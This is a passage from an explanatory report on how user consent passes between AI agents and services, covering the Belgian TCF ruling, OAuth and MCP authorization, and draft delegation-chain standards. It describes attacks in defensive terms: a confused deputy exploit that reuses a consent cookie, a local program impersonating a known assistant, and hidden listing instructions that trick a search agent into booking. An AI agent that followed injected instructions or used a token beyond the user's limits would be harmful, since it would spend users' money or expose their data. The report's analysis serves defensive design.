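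The wider law is also unsettled. On 18 June 2026, the Council of member states removed Article 88b, which covered automated consent signals, from a draft EU law called the Digital Omnibus. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*, reports that a coalition wants the European Parliament to restore the article and make the signals binding for each controller and each purpose, which is more detail than the TC String can express. In October the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) found gaps in EU rules on transparency and user control, and warned that growing AI use could make the market's problems worse.

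### Which failures agents would repeat

Most of the failures found in the Belgian case would recur if assistants, tool servers and booking companies passed on consent the way advertising companies do, by attaching a short record to each request and trusting the recipient to read it. For the Lisbon booking, that record might be "passport number: hotel only".

| Failure | What the authority or the court found | With a consent record passed between agents |
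|---|---|---|
| No legal ground for the record itself | IAB Europe never asked users whether it could record their choices in a string and share it with a large number of companies | Easier to avoid, because the record belongs to a booking the traveller asked for |
| Unclear information | Users could not foresee how far their data would travel or with what effect, and IAB Europe did not tell them that it was a controller | Likely to be worse, because the agent picks some recipients after she has given her instruction |
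| Weak protection against false signals | IAB Europe checked each CMP's software once, but not individual strings | Recurs wherever a company simply accepts an agent's word that the user agreed |
| Poor accountability | IAB Europe had no record of its processing under the TCF, no risk assessment and no agreement on who had which duties | Recurs, with the evidence spread over several companies' logs |

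On the first failure, the Market Court thought the lack of consent especially serious where a user had refused everything, since the system still produced a string about them and sent it out. The traveller's record would be sent with her name, so it would clearly be personal data. It could also reveal more than a TC String does, because a condition such as "don't tell my employer about the clinic appointment" discloses the appointment it is meant to keep private. A company that needs the record to carry out her booking could probably rely on its contract with her. An organisation that only wrote the format has no contract with her, which is one reason IAB Europe lost this point.

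False signals would probably be a bigger problem for agents than for advertising. A CMP writes the TC String in a fixed code, and other companies are supposed to pass it on unchanged. Agents often pass instructions to one another in ordinary language, and each may rephrase them. "Give my passport number only to the hotel" can become "share passport details as needed for the booking" without anyone intending to deceive. A signature on the original record would let a recipient detect the change. Contracts alone would not be enough for a joint controller, since the court required measures that could prevent forged strings even though IAB Europe's rules already prohibited them.

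Withdrawing consent would be difficult because whoever maintains the format has no access to the copies, which is also why the authority did not order IAB Europe to delete old strings. The traveller also has no banner to reopen. The authority observed that even users who were shown a banner could not easily reopen it, or ask which companies had received their data through an auction, but it did not have the evidence to find a breach.

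### What the comparison with advertising misses

An ad exchange works for publishers and advertisers, and it gains nothing if the reader refuses consent. The traveller's assistant works for her and can look for a booking that meets her passport condition. The assistant also has time to do this, which participants in an ad auction don't.

Another difference is that a bid request goes to many companies at once, whereas a booking passes through a few, most of which need at least some of the data to do what the traveller wants. Consent often isn't the right legal ground for those companies, and it is more useful to ask whether they received more data than they needed.

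These advantages mostly end once the assistant passes the request to another service. The tool server, the aggregator and the analytics firm work for themselves or for each other, much like advertising vendors. They can't see the conversation in which the traveller stated her condition, and they may profit from ignoring that condition. The company behind the assistant may also have its own interests, for example if it earns commission on bookings. The comparison with advertising is therefore fairly strong for the services behind the assistant, though weak for the assistant itself.

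Advertising has a better starting point in one respect, because IAB Europe keeps a register of companies and can suspend them. An open protocol such as MCP has no membership, so anyone can run a server and nobody can exclude it from the protocol as a whole.

### Whether the authors of agent protocols could be joint controllers

Neither the rulings nor the law firms' commentaries on them deal with AI agents, so any answer about agents is an inference from the Court's reasoning. Orrick's *CJEU Issues Landmark Adtech Decision on Personal Data and Joint Control* (2024) phrases one of the questions before the Court as whether an organisation is a joint controller if it offers a standard. That wording would also cover agent protocols, but the Court's answer depended on IAB Europe's particular position.

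A company that promotes a protocol because it sells agents would probably meet the "own purposes" condition as easily as IAB Europe did. The other conditions are harder to meet. The MCP specification requires user consent, but it doesn't prescribe a consent record comparable to the TC String or say who must store it. MCP's developers also have no general right to demand records from everyone who uses the protocol. IAB Europe's right to demand records was one reason it counted as able to identify people. On these facts, a company that publishes such a protocol looks unlikely to be a joint controller merely because it published it.

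The risk would grow with control. A payment network would closely resemble IAB Europe if it required shops to use its consent record, set the format and storage, inspected the records and expelled shops that broke the rules. The operator of a directory of approved tool servers would fall in between, depending on whether its admission rules also determined how the servers handled consent data. Even if they did, going by the Belgian case, the operator would probably be responsible for the consent record but not for an aggregator's misuse of the passport number, unless its rules had also shaped that use.

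This gives industry bodies a reason to publish loose specifications, because a body that writes and enforces detailed consent rules takes on legal duties that it may otherwise escape. Detailed, enforced rules probably protect users better. The limit on later processing weakens the incentive, and Feehan's remark suggests that an industry body can tolerate the narrower liability.

Applying the rulings takes less guesswork when advertising agents receive the TC String itself. PPC Land reports that Anthony Katsur, who heads IAB Tech Lab, wants safeguards including the TCF built into agent systems before they grow large. If that happens, IAB Europe would probably remain a joint controller for recording and sharing the string, whether an agent or an older program reads it. The companies that decide what their agents do with the data would be responsible for that use.

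## How a user grants an agent access to one service

The traveller does see one consent screen on the Lisbon route, though probably not on the day she books. Before the assistant can use her account with a travel company, she has to connect the account, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application access to another service without sharing her password. With OAuth, the service that holds the data releases it only after checking the application's credential, whereas the TC String is sent with the data and works only if the recipient obeys it.

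Before OAuth, people gave the application their password. Hardt (2012) lists the drawbacks in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*. The application had to store the password and gained overly broad access to the account. The user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth instead gives each application its own access token. This credential is usually short-lived, and the service uses it to determine what its holder may do.

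### The authorization code flow

OAuth defines four roles. The traveller is the resource owner, who can grant access. The assistant is the client, the application that requests access. The resource server, which on the Lisbon route is the tool server, holds her account and takes bookings. The authorization server shows the consent screen and issues tokens. Here the travel company runs both servers, though a different company could run each.

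OAuth has several variants. Agents that connect through MCP normally use the authorization code flow:

1. The traveller taps "Connect travel account", and the assistant opens her browser at the authorization server. The link contains the assistant's identifier, the scopes it wants (a scope is a named permission), a return address and a value that lets the assistant match the reply to its request.
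2. She signs in. Her password goes only to the authorization server.
3. The authorization server shows a consent screen, typically with the assistant's name and a list of permissions such as "manage bookings". She taps "Allow".
4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the return address with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
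5. The assistant sends the code straight to the authorization server, which checks it and replies with an access token. Because of this extra step, the token never passes through her browser, where other software might read it.
6. The assistant attaches the token to its calls. The tool server checks the token and then searches or books.

The user grants access once, perhaps months before the Lisbon trip. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. So when she asks for a hotel, the assistant may already have the access it needs, in which case she sees no consent screen.

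### What "manage bookings" leaves out

When the traveller tapped "Allow", she agreed to let one application call one service on her behalf, with only the permissions listed. She did not agree to any particular booking.

Scopes are short pieces of text, and each authorization server defines what its own scopes mean. One travel company's "manage bookings" might cover only new reservations, while another's might also let the assistant cancel her flight next month. The meaning can also change after she has agreed. The Model Context Protocol's security guide for developers lists "silent scope semantic changes" among common mistakes. The authorization server can also grant different scopes from the ones the application requested. Hardt requires the server to tell the application when it does this, but doesn't require it to tell the user.

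Most of the traveller's instruction has no place in the scope:

| | Her instruction | What "manage bookings" records |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Two nights in Lisbon | Nothing, so any booking qualifies |
| Recipients | Passport number only to the hotel | Nothing about where the tool server sends her data |
| Amount | Under €300 for the stay | Nothing |
| End | When she has a room | Nothing about the task; access can continue for as long as the assistant can renew its token |

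The scope would allow a €900 suite in Madrid, ten bookings in a row, or a booking made next year because the agent misunderstood a remark. The tool server might have its own limits, but it can't enforce the user's limits unless it receives them.

Scopes are meant only to keep applications out of parts of an account that they don't need. For example, an assistant that may only read bookings can't make one. The problem comes when a company treats a tap on "Allow" as consent to whatever the assistant later does with the token. The consent screen meets the GDPR's condition of a clear act of agreement reasonably well, but it does badly on the condition that consent be for a specific purpose.

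An application can also request permission in structured fields instead of scope strings, using an extension called Rich Authorization Requests. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a newer draft standard, includes this extension as an option. The fields could hold a price limit or a date. Both companies would have to support the same fields, and someone, probably the assistant, would have to translate the traveller's sentence into them correctly.

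### How MCP uses OAuth

Under OAuth, developers traditionally registered their applications with a service in advance. This is impractical for an assistant, which may connect to tool servers its developer has never heard of. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's 28 July 2026 revision, therefore describes how a client and a server with no earlier relationship can connect. Its rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft successor to the 2012 standard.

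Authorization is optional in MCP, and MCP's rules for it apply only to servers that a client reaches over the web. A server that communicates directly with a client on the same computer should take its credentials from its local environment, such as a settings file, so it doesn't go through this flow.

For a tool server on the web, the first step is discovery. The assistant calls the server without a token, and the server refuses with error code 401 ("unauthorized") and points to a file that names its authorization server. The assistant reads the file, looks up the authorization server's details and opens the traveller's browser at that server's authorization page. When the browser returns with a code, the assistant checks which authorization server issued it, if the reply identifies the issuer. Without this check, a malicious authorization server might trick the assistant into handing over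 a code from a legitimate one.

The consent screen also has to identify the assistant. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the preferred method for a client and server with no prior relationship is a metadata document, a short file that the assistant's maker publishes at a web address, which serves as the assistant's identifier. The file contains at least that identifier, the assistant's name and its permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the identifier matches the web address and that the return address is on the list, and puts the name on the consent screen. An older method, dynamic registration, lets clients register automatically. The July revision deprecates it but still allows it for older servers.

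These checks show that the assistant's maker controls a web address, but not that the assistant's name is accurate, because the maker wrote the file. Programs on the user's own computer are harder to check because their return address is often just "localhost", meaning "this computer", and the file can't prove which program is listening there. A malicious program could use a well-known assistant's file, and the traveller would then see that assistant's name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* therefore requires authorization servers to display the host name of the return address clearly. This helps users who know what a host name is and that "localhost" deserves a second look, but they are probably a minority.

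Each token is also bound to an audience, the one server that should accept it. The assistant must name the tool server both when it opens the consent screen and when it exchanges the code, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other server. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* points out that these rules have been mandatory since mid-2025, so they are not among the July changes. If the authorization server supports the binding, someone who steals the traveller's token can't use it at an unrelated service.

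Audience binding restricts only where the token can be used, and nothing else in this flow limits who receives the user's data. Once the assistant puts the passport number into a booking request, the tool server can send it to anyone.

### Asking for more access later

An assistant doesn't have to request every permission at the start. The traveller could first allow it only to search. When it later tries to create a booking, the tool server returns error 403 ("forbidden") and identifies the missing scope. The assistant then requests a new token from the authorization server, which normally means another consent screen. MCP calls this step-up authorization.

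Step-up requests produce better consent than one long list because the traveller sees "manage bookings" when she wants a room and can tell why the assistant is asking. Model Context Protocol's security guide similarly recommends starting with a small set of low-risk permissions, because a single broad scope "masks user intent per operation" and people turn down screens that list too many permissions.

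The rules can still lead to broad requests. If the server's first refusal doesn't specify the necessary scopes, the assistant should request every scope on the server's published list. The guide's reasoning is that a general-purpose client lacks the information about each service to choose, so the authorization server and the user can decide on the consent screen. But the traveller has even less information about the service's permissions than the assistant does. The guide also describes how an attacker benefits from a stolen token if a server published all its scopes and the client requested them all. The published list is supposed to contain only the minimum scopes for basic functions, so the safety of the fallback depends on how short server operators keep the list.

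Permissions also accumulate. When the assistant requests a new scope, it should also request all its earlier ones again, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The procedure has no step for dropping "manage bookings" after the hotel confirms. A server may also include scopes that it expects the client to need soon. This interrupts the traveller less often, but again asks her about things she hasn't requested.

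If she isn't there to answer a step-up request, the assistant has to wait or give up.

### How consent can be reused for the wrong client

Some tool servers mainly pass requests to another company's API. Suppose the traveller's tool server connects many assistants to one large travel platform. The platform may assign the tool server a single client identifier, regardless of which assistant is using it.

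When the traveller connects her assistant, the platform shows a consent screen asking whether the tool server may use her account. She agrees, and the platform stores a cookie in her browser so that it won't have to ask again. Later, an attacker registers their own client with the tool server and gets her to open a link that starts a new connection. Because the request comes from the same tool server and her browser still has the cookie, the platform skips the consent screen. The attacker's client, which she has never heard of, can then obtain access to her account through the tool server.

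Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority for the wrong party. The platform's record correctly showed that she had approved the tool server. But the record had no field for the assistant she had in mind, so it applied equally to any other client.

The remedy is separate consent for each client. Before such an intermediary sends the user to the outside platform, it must show its own consent page. According to the security guide, the page has to name the client, list the permissions the client would get at the platform and show the address that will receive the credentials. The intermediary keeps a list of approved clients for each user and checks it every time. If it uses cookies to remember the answer, each cookie must be bound to a particular client, "not just 'user has consented'".

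The intermediary must not set the cookie that lets a connection proceed until the user has approved the connection. If it set the cookie earlier, an attacker could construct a link that bypassed the consent screen.

The attack depends on dynamic registration, so it should become rarer as servers drop that feature. The remedy is less convenient for users, who may now see one page from the tool server and another from the platform. It also depends on the page naming the client accurately. Still, it is a rare case of a technical standard that ties consent to a particular pair of parties, much as the GDPR requires that people know who will use their data.

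### Why a server may not forward the user's token

After the traveller connects her account, the tool server receives her token with each call. It then has to contact the aggregator. MCP requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbids it from sending them to anyone else, so the tool server cannot use the simplest design, which would be to pass her token along.

The security guide gives several reasons. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others. A forwarded token may let a client avoid the tool server's controls, such as limits on the number of requests. The aggregator's log may also show a call from the traveller's assistant when the tool server made it, so investigators would have trouble working out who had done what after an incident.

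So the tool server needs a separate token, issued by the aggregator's own authorization server. If the traveller has an account with the aggregator, the tool server can act as an OAuth client and send her through another consent screen. More often, as in the Lisbon case, she has no account there, and the tool server uses its own credential under its contract with the aggregator. OAuth's variant for this, called client credentials, lets an application act for itself or under an earlier arrangement, with no user taking part.

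In the second case, the traveller's consent isn't passed on beyond the first hop. The aggregator receives only a valid credential belonging to the tool server and a guest's name in a form. It has no way to check whether she approved anything, which assistant she used or what limits she set, so a dishonest tool server could book in the name of anyone whose details it held.

The ban keeps little important information from the aggregator, because her token contained little. If the tool server had forwarded it, the aggregator might have learned who she was and that she had allowed "manage bookings", but not her conditions about the €300 and the passport number. Token exchange, in which a service trades one token for another that still identifies the user, can identify her to later services, but her conditions need to be recorded some other way.

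### When an employer approves the connection

At work, the employer can make the decision instead of the user. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) announced on 18 June 2026 that the MCP extension of the same name (EMA) was stable. The extension lets an organisation approve MCP connections for its staff through its identity provider, the system employees use to sign in to all their work tools. Okta was the first to support EMA.

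Suppose the traveller is going to Lisbon on business and her employer provides the assistant. An administrator approves the travel company's server once, perhaps for everyone in the sales department. When the traveller signs in to the assistant, the identity provider confirms who she is. The assistant then requests an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) from the identity provider. This is a short-lived signed statement that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server" (Model Context Protocol, *Identity assertion*). The identity provider checks the employer's rules before signing. The assistant sends the statement to the travel company's authorization server, which can still refuse or narrow the access. If that server accepts, it issues an ordinary access token, and the traveller never sees a consent screen.

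A sample ID-JAG in the draft standard by Parecki and colleagues identifies the employee, the client, the service and two scopes, for reading chat messages and their history. It records how the employee signed in and expires 1,000 seconds after the identity provider issues it. None of the fields the draft defines records whether the employee agreed to the connection.

The case for EMA is strong where the data belong to the employer. Without it, a new employee must authorize each service separately, and the security team can't apply the same rules to everyone or see in one place who has connected what. An employee might also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, which introduced a test version for business customers of its assistant Claude, quotes an IT engineer whose company connected 2,000 employees with "zero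 extra steps". Consent screens probably meant little at work anyway, because employees who need the tools for their jobs have little real choice about tapping "Allow". The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that oversees MCP, concludes that for a company's outside applications, "asking each user to consent is the wrong model".

EMA should also make it easier to end access. Anthropic notes that because assistants can renew tokens without interrupting anyone, administrators can make tokens expire sooner, so a departing employee loses access quickly. The extension's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, describes revocation as immediate across all clients. That seems too strong, since a token that a service has already issued would normally work until it expires. Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from companies that sell or have adopted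 the system, and none of them has published a comparison of how much data leaks with and without it.

The main objection to EMA is that it replaces consent with authorization. Auth0 sells identity software, and its *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) presents the underlying method as a welcome shift in authorization "from the individual to the organization". But work accounts contain private matters as well as company records. With EMA, an employer could connect a calendar containing fertility appointments, like that of the fictional user Emma, to an assistant when the employee first logs in, without giving her a chance to object or move the appointments elsewhere. An employer can tell staff what it has connected and let them turn those connections off, but the extension's documentation includes neither in its steps for implementers.

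Another worry is that the method may spread beyond employers. The same documentation calls the user-driven model "ideal" for consumer applications, because it gives people control over what uses their data. But the draft standard behind EMA is not limited to employers. Parecki and colleagues also describe a company that signs customers in to its own app and depends on outside firms for services such as analytics and fraud detection. The company would arrange for the app to obtain tokens on the customer's behalf, without a separate prompt for each firm. A travel company, for example, has a much weaker claim to decide who sees a customer's data than an employer has to decide who sees its own sales records.

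The draft would often take nothing away from customers. Hardt's 2012 standard already let an authorization server establish approval "via other means" than asking the user. The fraud-scoring service on the Lisbon route already receives the traveller's card and device details without any consent screen. Under the draft, it could receive them with a token that identifies her and limits what the app may request. That would make it easier to trace what happened to her data, though nobody would have asked her first.

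## How permission is passed from one agent or service to the next

The tool server is not allowed to forward the traveller's token to the aggregator, but it could use token exchange to get a new one that still identifies her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, January 2020) defines this method. A service sends the token it received to an authorization server, which returns a token for the next service.

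OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. Most newer designs for agents are only Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, it lapses after six months unless someone renews it, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as "work in progress". The agent drafts discussed here are all individual drafts, so they express their authors' views and have no official status as standards.

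### Impersonation and delegation

A token can name the traveller alone, or it can also name whoever is acting for her. Jones and colleagues call the first arrangement impersonation, because the receiving service can't distinguish the assistant's request from one she made herself. In delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity and the service sees both parties. A delegation token for the assistant might look like this:

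```
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "aud": "travel-company",
  "scope": "search_hotels create_booking",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

The `sub` (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the token conveys, `aud` (audience) identifies the token's intended recipient, and `act` (actor) identifies the party using it. Without the `act` field, this would be an impersonation token.

A service may mistake an agent for a person if the agent logs in with that person's credentials. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a text-only agent that uses a doctor's credentials to log in to a telemedicine portal. The portal treats the agent as the doctor, so it doesn't warn anyone that the agent can't watch a specialist's video assessment, and the agent suggests a diagnosis without it. If the agent had been identified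 as an AI, the portal could have requested a human review.

Delegation is better for consent in most respects. For example, the travel company could let agents make only refundable bookings, and after a mistake its log would show that the assistant had acted. The main advantage of impersonation is convenience, since a service that recognises only human account holders can accept the token unchanged. Jones and colleagues leave the choice to the authorization server, but they note that delegation requires a second token to identify the actor. A developer who takes the shortest route and sends only the user's token will probably end up with impersonation.

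Suppose the assistant now passes the search to a specialised agent run by another company. After another exchange, the token names both agents:

```
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "aud": "travel-company",
  "scope": "search_hotels",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and those nested inside it identify earlier actors. Jones and colleagues call the earlier entries "informational only" and forbid services from using them to decide whether to allow a request. So the travel company can see that the request came through the assistant, but it may not refuse the request for that reason. The entries also contain only identities, so they don't show what the assistant was allowed to do when it handed over the work.

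### Why authority may only shrink

The search agent's token has one permission, while the assistant's had two. Token exchange allows this narrowing but doesn't require it. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse.

Designs for agents usually add a stricter rule that the permissions at each hop must be a subset of those at the previous hop. If P₀ is what the traveller allowed, P₁ what the assistant may do and P₂ what the search agent may do, then P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires this for scopes. The authorization server must check it before issuing a token, and the service that receives the token must check it again.

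For the hotel booking, the rule could work out like this:

| | Assistant | Search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Search, and make one booking | Search only |
| Place and dates | Lisbon, her two nights | The same |
| Money | Under €300 for the stay | Nothing to spend, and only rooms that fit the €300 limit |
| Passport number | May go to the hotel | No access |

If hidden instructions in a listing trick the search agent into trying to book a room, the travel company refuses because the agent's token lacks `create_booking`. The rule's main advantage is that it works even if the model doesn't detect the trick. If the attacker tricks the assistant instead, the damage is limited to one booking under €300, provided the travel company enforces those limits.

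The subset rule works less well for totals. The assistant could hire two booking agents and give each a €300 limit. Each limit is within what the traveller allowed, but together the agents could spend €600. To prevent this, somebody has to track their combined spending. The draft by Liu and colleagues covers delegation chains that run in a single line. It leaves for later work more complex arrangements, such as several paths that meet at the same agent.

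The rule also covers only what an agent may do with its token. If the assistant mentions the passport number in a message to the search agent, no scope stops the search agent from repeating it.

### The main designs

In a January 2025 paper, South and colleagues propose a delegation system that uses three tokens. The first is an ordinary ID token, issued by a login service, that describes the user. The second, an agent-ID token, describes the agent and can list its limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs herself. It refers to the other two, states what the agent may do and sets an expiry date.

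Since the signature is hers, a dishonest authorization server couldn't invent a delegation. But she would need a signing key, which her phone or the company behind the assistant would probably manage for her. South and colleagues write that the signature ensures she "knowingly granted" the listed privileges. That is too optimistic, because people sign things they haven't read.

Their paper also covers how a user's instruction becomes a rule. They consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce by itself, since the meaning of a phrase like "sensitive data" depends on context. They propose that a language model translate the user's sentence into structured rules, which she then reviews. They recommend starting with limits on resources, such as which folders or accounts the agent can open, because these are easier to list than tasks. The traveller's €300 limit would translate well, but "within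 reach of the city centre" would not. They leave how reliably models translate such instructions to future work.

Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, focus on the consent screen. They object that token exchange assumes a service already has the user's token and doesn't explain how the user agreed to the agent. In their version of the authorization code flow, the application names a specific agent in its request. The consent screen should show the application, the agent and the scopes, and the agent must then prove its identity before the server issues a token. This addresses one complaint about ordinary OAuth, that people approve an application without knowing which agent will use the access. However, the draft makes the screen optional, and most people would learn little from an agent name like the one in its sample token, `actor-finance-v1`.

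McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the more basic problem that services record actors in incompatible ways. Many infer the agent from the application's client identifier. This fails when several agents share one registration, which is also the weakness behind the confused deputy attack. McGuinness standardises the `act` field across several kinds of token and adds a label for the type of actor, such as a person, a service or an AI agent. In the draft's example, Alice authorises an agent to book a business trip. The request passes from her employer to a booking provider and its internal systems. Each organisation issues its own token, but Alice remains the subject throughout.

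The draft deliberately sets no rule on whether an actor should be allowed to act for someone. It also doesn't let a service verify earlier hops independently. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), starts from the problem that a service can often see the chain without having separately signed evidence of those hops.

*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to pass on permission without contacting the authorization server at most hops. The server issues a root token tied to the first client's cryptographic key, and that client can sign a narrower token for the next one. The receiving service checks the whole sequence of tokens. This should be faster when an assistant uses many short-lived helpers, but the authorization server can no longer pause a delegation to ask the user about it.

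*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), by Liu, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, describes the most complete design. It combines identity, policy, consent evidence and delegation chains.

| Design | Who vouches for a delegation | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The user, by signing it | Research paper, January 2025 |
| Senarath and Dissanayaka | The authorization server, normally after a consent screen naming the agent | Individual draft, expired 27 February 2026 |
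| McGuinness | The authorization server of each organisation on the route | Individual draft of April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Li and colleagues | Each client, with its own key | Individual draft, valid until 25 January 2027 |
| Liu and colleagues | The authorization server, and preferably the delegating agent too | Individual drafts; the integration draft is valid until 7 January 2027 |

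### How the integration draft turns a request into a policy

Liu and colleagues describe their framework as a profile of existing specifications that adds no new mechanisms. This is a generous description, since four of its six components are companion drafts that they developed alongside it. The foundation is older. A request under RFC 9396, the May 2023 specification for Rich Authorization Requests, is a list of objects, and each object's type determines its other fields. A travel company could define a type for hotels:

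```
{
  "type": "hotel_booking",
  "city": "Lisbon",
  "nights": 2,
  "total_below_eur": 300
}
```

A different travel company might use another name for `hotel_booking`. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using one general type that contains a small program. They write the program in Rego, an existing language for access rules. The traveller's limits might become:

```
default allow = false

allow {
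  input.action == "create_booking"
  input.city == "Lisbon"
  input.nights == 2
  input.total_eur < 300
}
```

The policy refuses every request that doesn't meet all four conditions. The process for approving and using it goes roughly as follows:

1. The traveller signs in, and the assistant obtains a signed statement of who she is, using the method behind ID-JAG.
2. The assistant sends this statement and the policy to the travel company's authorization server.
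3. The server checks both. If she has to approve the request, it replies with a link to a consent page.
4. The assistant opens the link in her browser. The page describes the operation in words, and she allows or denies it.
5. The server issues a token that identifies her and the assistant and includes the policy, or a link to it, with a record of her approval.
6. Whenever the assistant makes a request, the travel company runs the policy against it and accepts or refuses.

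Liu and colleagues assume that developers wrote the assistant's ordinary code correctly but that its language model may be wrong or compromised. Since the travel company runs the policy, the model can't bypass the €300 limit. But the traveller approves a description in words, while the server enforces a program that she probably couldn't read, so the protection depends on the two matching. If the program omits `input.nights == 2`, the description may still mention two nights, and every later check will succeed.

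When a service refuses an agent's request, it may also return a list of the policy conditions and scopes it requires, and the agent builds a new request to match. Developers then don't have to program each service's rules in advance, but a company that wants more data than it needs can propose what the traveller will be asked to permit. The consent page is the main safeguard against this, and a company adopting the framework in stages may not have one. The draft allows administrators to assign policies without the user's consent, and only its most advanced level requires her approval while the agent runs.

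A policy that the recipient evaluates can't keep data from that recipient, so it is poorly suited to the passport condition. The travel company could reject any search request that contains a passport number, but only after receiving the number.

### Evidence of what the user was shown

The framework is also meant to preserve the wording the traveller saw, which a TC String does not preserve. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed record of the text on the consent page, how the user confirmed it and when. In the paper's example, the user clicked a button to confirm "Add items under $50 to cart". For the Lisbon booking, the text could be "Book one hotel in Lisbon for two nights, under €300, and give your passport number only to the hotel".

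The record can also include a rating of how much the system interpreted her words, from none to low, medium or high. Adding an item to a cart with a default quantity of one is low. Deciding that "cheap" headphones cost at most $50 is medium, and turning "plan my trip to Tokyo" into flights, hotels and an itinerary is high. The traveller's request would probably be medium, or high if the assistant also arranged a transfer from the airport. A company could require fresh approval above a certain level, although the draft doesn't require this. The authorization server's signature on the evidence doesn't cover the rating, so only the signature on the whole token protects it.

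Liu and colleagues say the signature shows that the authorization server recorded a confirmation, but "does not independently prove that the user actually consented". The server controls both the consent page and the signing key, so a dishonest operator could fabricate the record. Liu and colleagues suggest adding the user's own signature where more certainty is needed, which is close to what South and colleagues proposed.

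One of the recommended values for recording how the user confirmed is `implicit_consent`. A record with that value could be authentic and correctly signed but still invalid as consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear act of agreement.

The evidence can't exist where no user takes part. The draft gives the example of OAuth's client credentials method, which the tool server on the Lisbon route normally uses with the aggregator. The two companies would have to change how they connect before the aggregator could receive any record of what the traveller approved.

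### Adding an agent to the chain

When the assistant delegates to the search agent, it requests a second token from the authorization server for that named agent. The server checks that the assistant's token is valid and permits delegation, that the search agent is genuine, and that the second token's scope is a subset of the first's. It then adds an entry to the delegation chain that identifies both agents and records the time. The entry can also include the policy for that delegation, a short summary and a reference to the traveller's original approval.

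The integration draft gives each entry two signatures, one from the delegating agent and one from the authorization server. Together they prevent the server from inventing a delegation and the agent from later denying one it made. The chain draft requires only the server's signature and recommends the agent's. If a company omits the agent's signature, everyone further along the chain has to trust the server alone.

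Comparing policies is harder than comparing scopes. A server can easily check that "under €200" is stricter than "under €300", but Rego policies are programs, and to show that one is stricter than another, the server has to show that the old policy would allow every request the new one allows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be computationally intractable for arbitrary policies. A service may then rely on the authorization server's signature as evidence that the comparison was made. The rule that authority may only shrink is therefore less firmly enforced for policies than for scopes, even though policies contain most of the traveller's limits.

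The authorization server also decides whether to ask the user again. It should ask when the assistant delegates to an agent the user hasn't authorized before, when the operation is risky, such as a payment, or when the work passes to another organisation. The search agent meets two of these conditions, so the traveller would normally get a request on her phone. The server may skip this if she gave a standing authorization earlier. In the chain draft's example, such an authorization lets one agent delegate inventory tasks to any agent in a named company's domain.

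Standing authorizations are convenient, and probably harmless for hotel searches. But they have the same problem as the advertising banner, where people accept a long list of recipients before knowing which will get the data.

### Propagate, reference or omit

The authorization server has to decide what happens to the traveller's consent evidence when it issues the search agent's token. Liu and colleagues set out three choices in the first version of their evidence draft:

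| Choice | What the new token contains | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Propagate | A full copy of the evidence | The new permission is a subset of the old one |
| Reference | An identifier, with which the service can fetch the record | Tokens become too large, or the record contains sensitive data |
| Omit | No evidence | The call stays within what she already approved and needs no proof of consent |

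This passage was removed from the second version later in June 2026, but the July integration draft still refers readers to it and summarises the choices.

Propagation is the recommended choice when permissions shrink, but the smaller an agent's task, the more of the copied record is irrelevant to it. The search agent, for example, needs only a city, dates and a price limit. A full copy of the evidence would also reveal that the traveller worries about her passport number. A reference would suit the search agent better, though the service would then have to contact the authorization server for the record, which would show the server when and where she is using her permission.

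Token size is another reason to use references. Each chain entry adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes, so a chain of five hops, the recommended maximum, could add up to 5 kilobytes to a token. Many web servers accept only about 8 kilobytes of headers in total.

### When consent gets old

Copying the evidence of a user's consent into a new token doesn't renew the consent. In the chain draft's longest example, a user approves a shopping task, one agent delegates to another 15 minutes later, and a third agent receives its token 30 minutes after the approval. The evidence in that last token still shows the time of the original approval, so a service can tell how old the consent is.

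The first version of the evidence draft recommends that companies set a maximum age for evidence of a user's approval, in minutes for sensitive operations such as payments and perhaps in hours for others. When a client renews an expired token, the age is still counted from the original approval. If the new token would allow more than the user approved, the server must not attach the old evidence and should ask the user again.

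Such time limits would cause little trouble for the Lisbon booking, which takes twenty minutes, but they would be awkward if she asked the assistant to watch prices for three weeks and book when a room fell below €250. With a limit of a few hours, the assistant would have to interrupt her repeatedly about a booking she still wants. With a three-week limit, it could book the room after her meeting had moved to Porto. The age of a permission is only a rough guide to whether her circumstances or wishes have changed, which no field in the token can record.

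### How authority widens anyway

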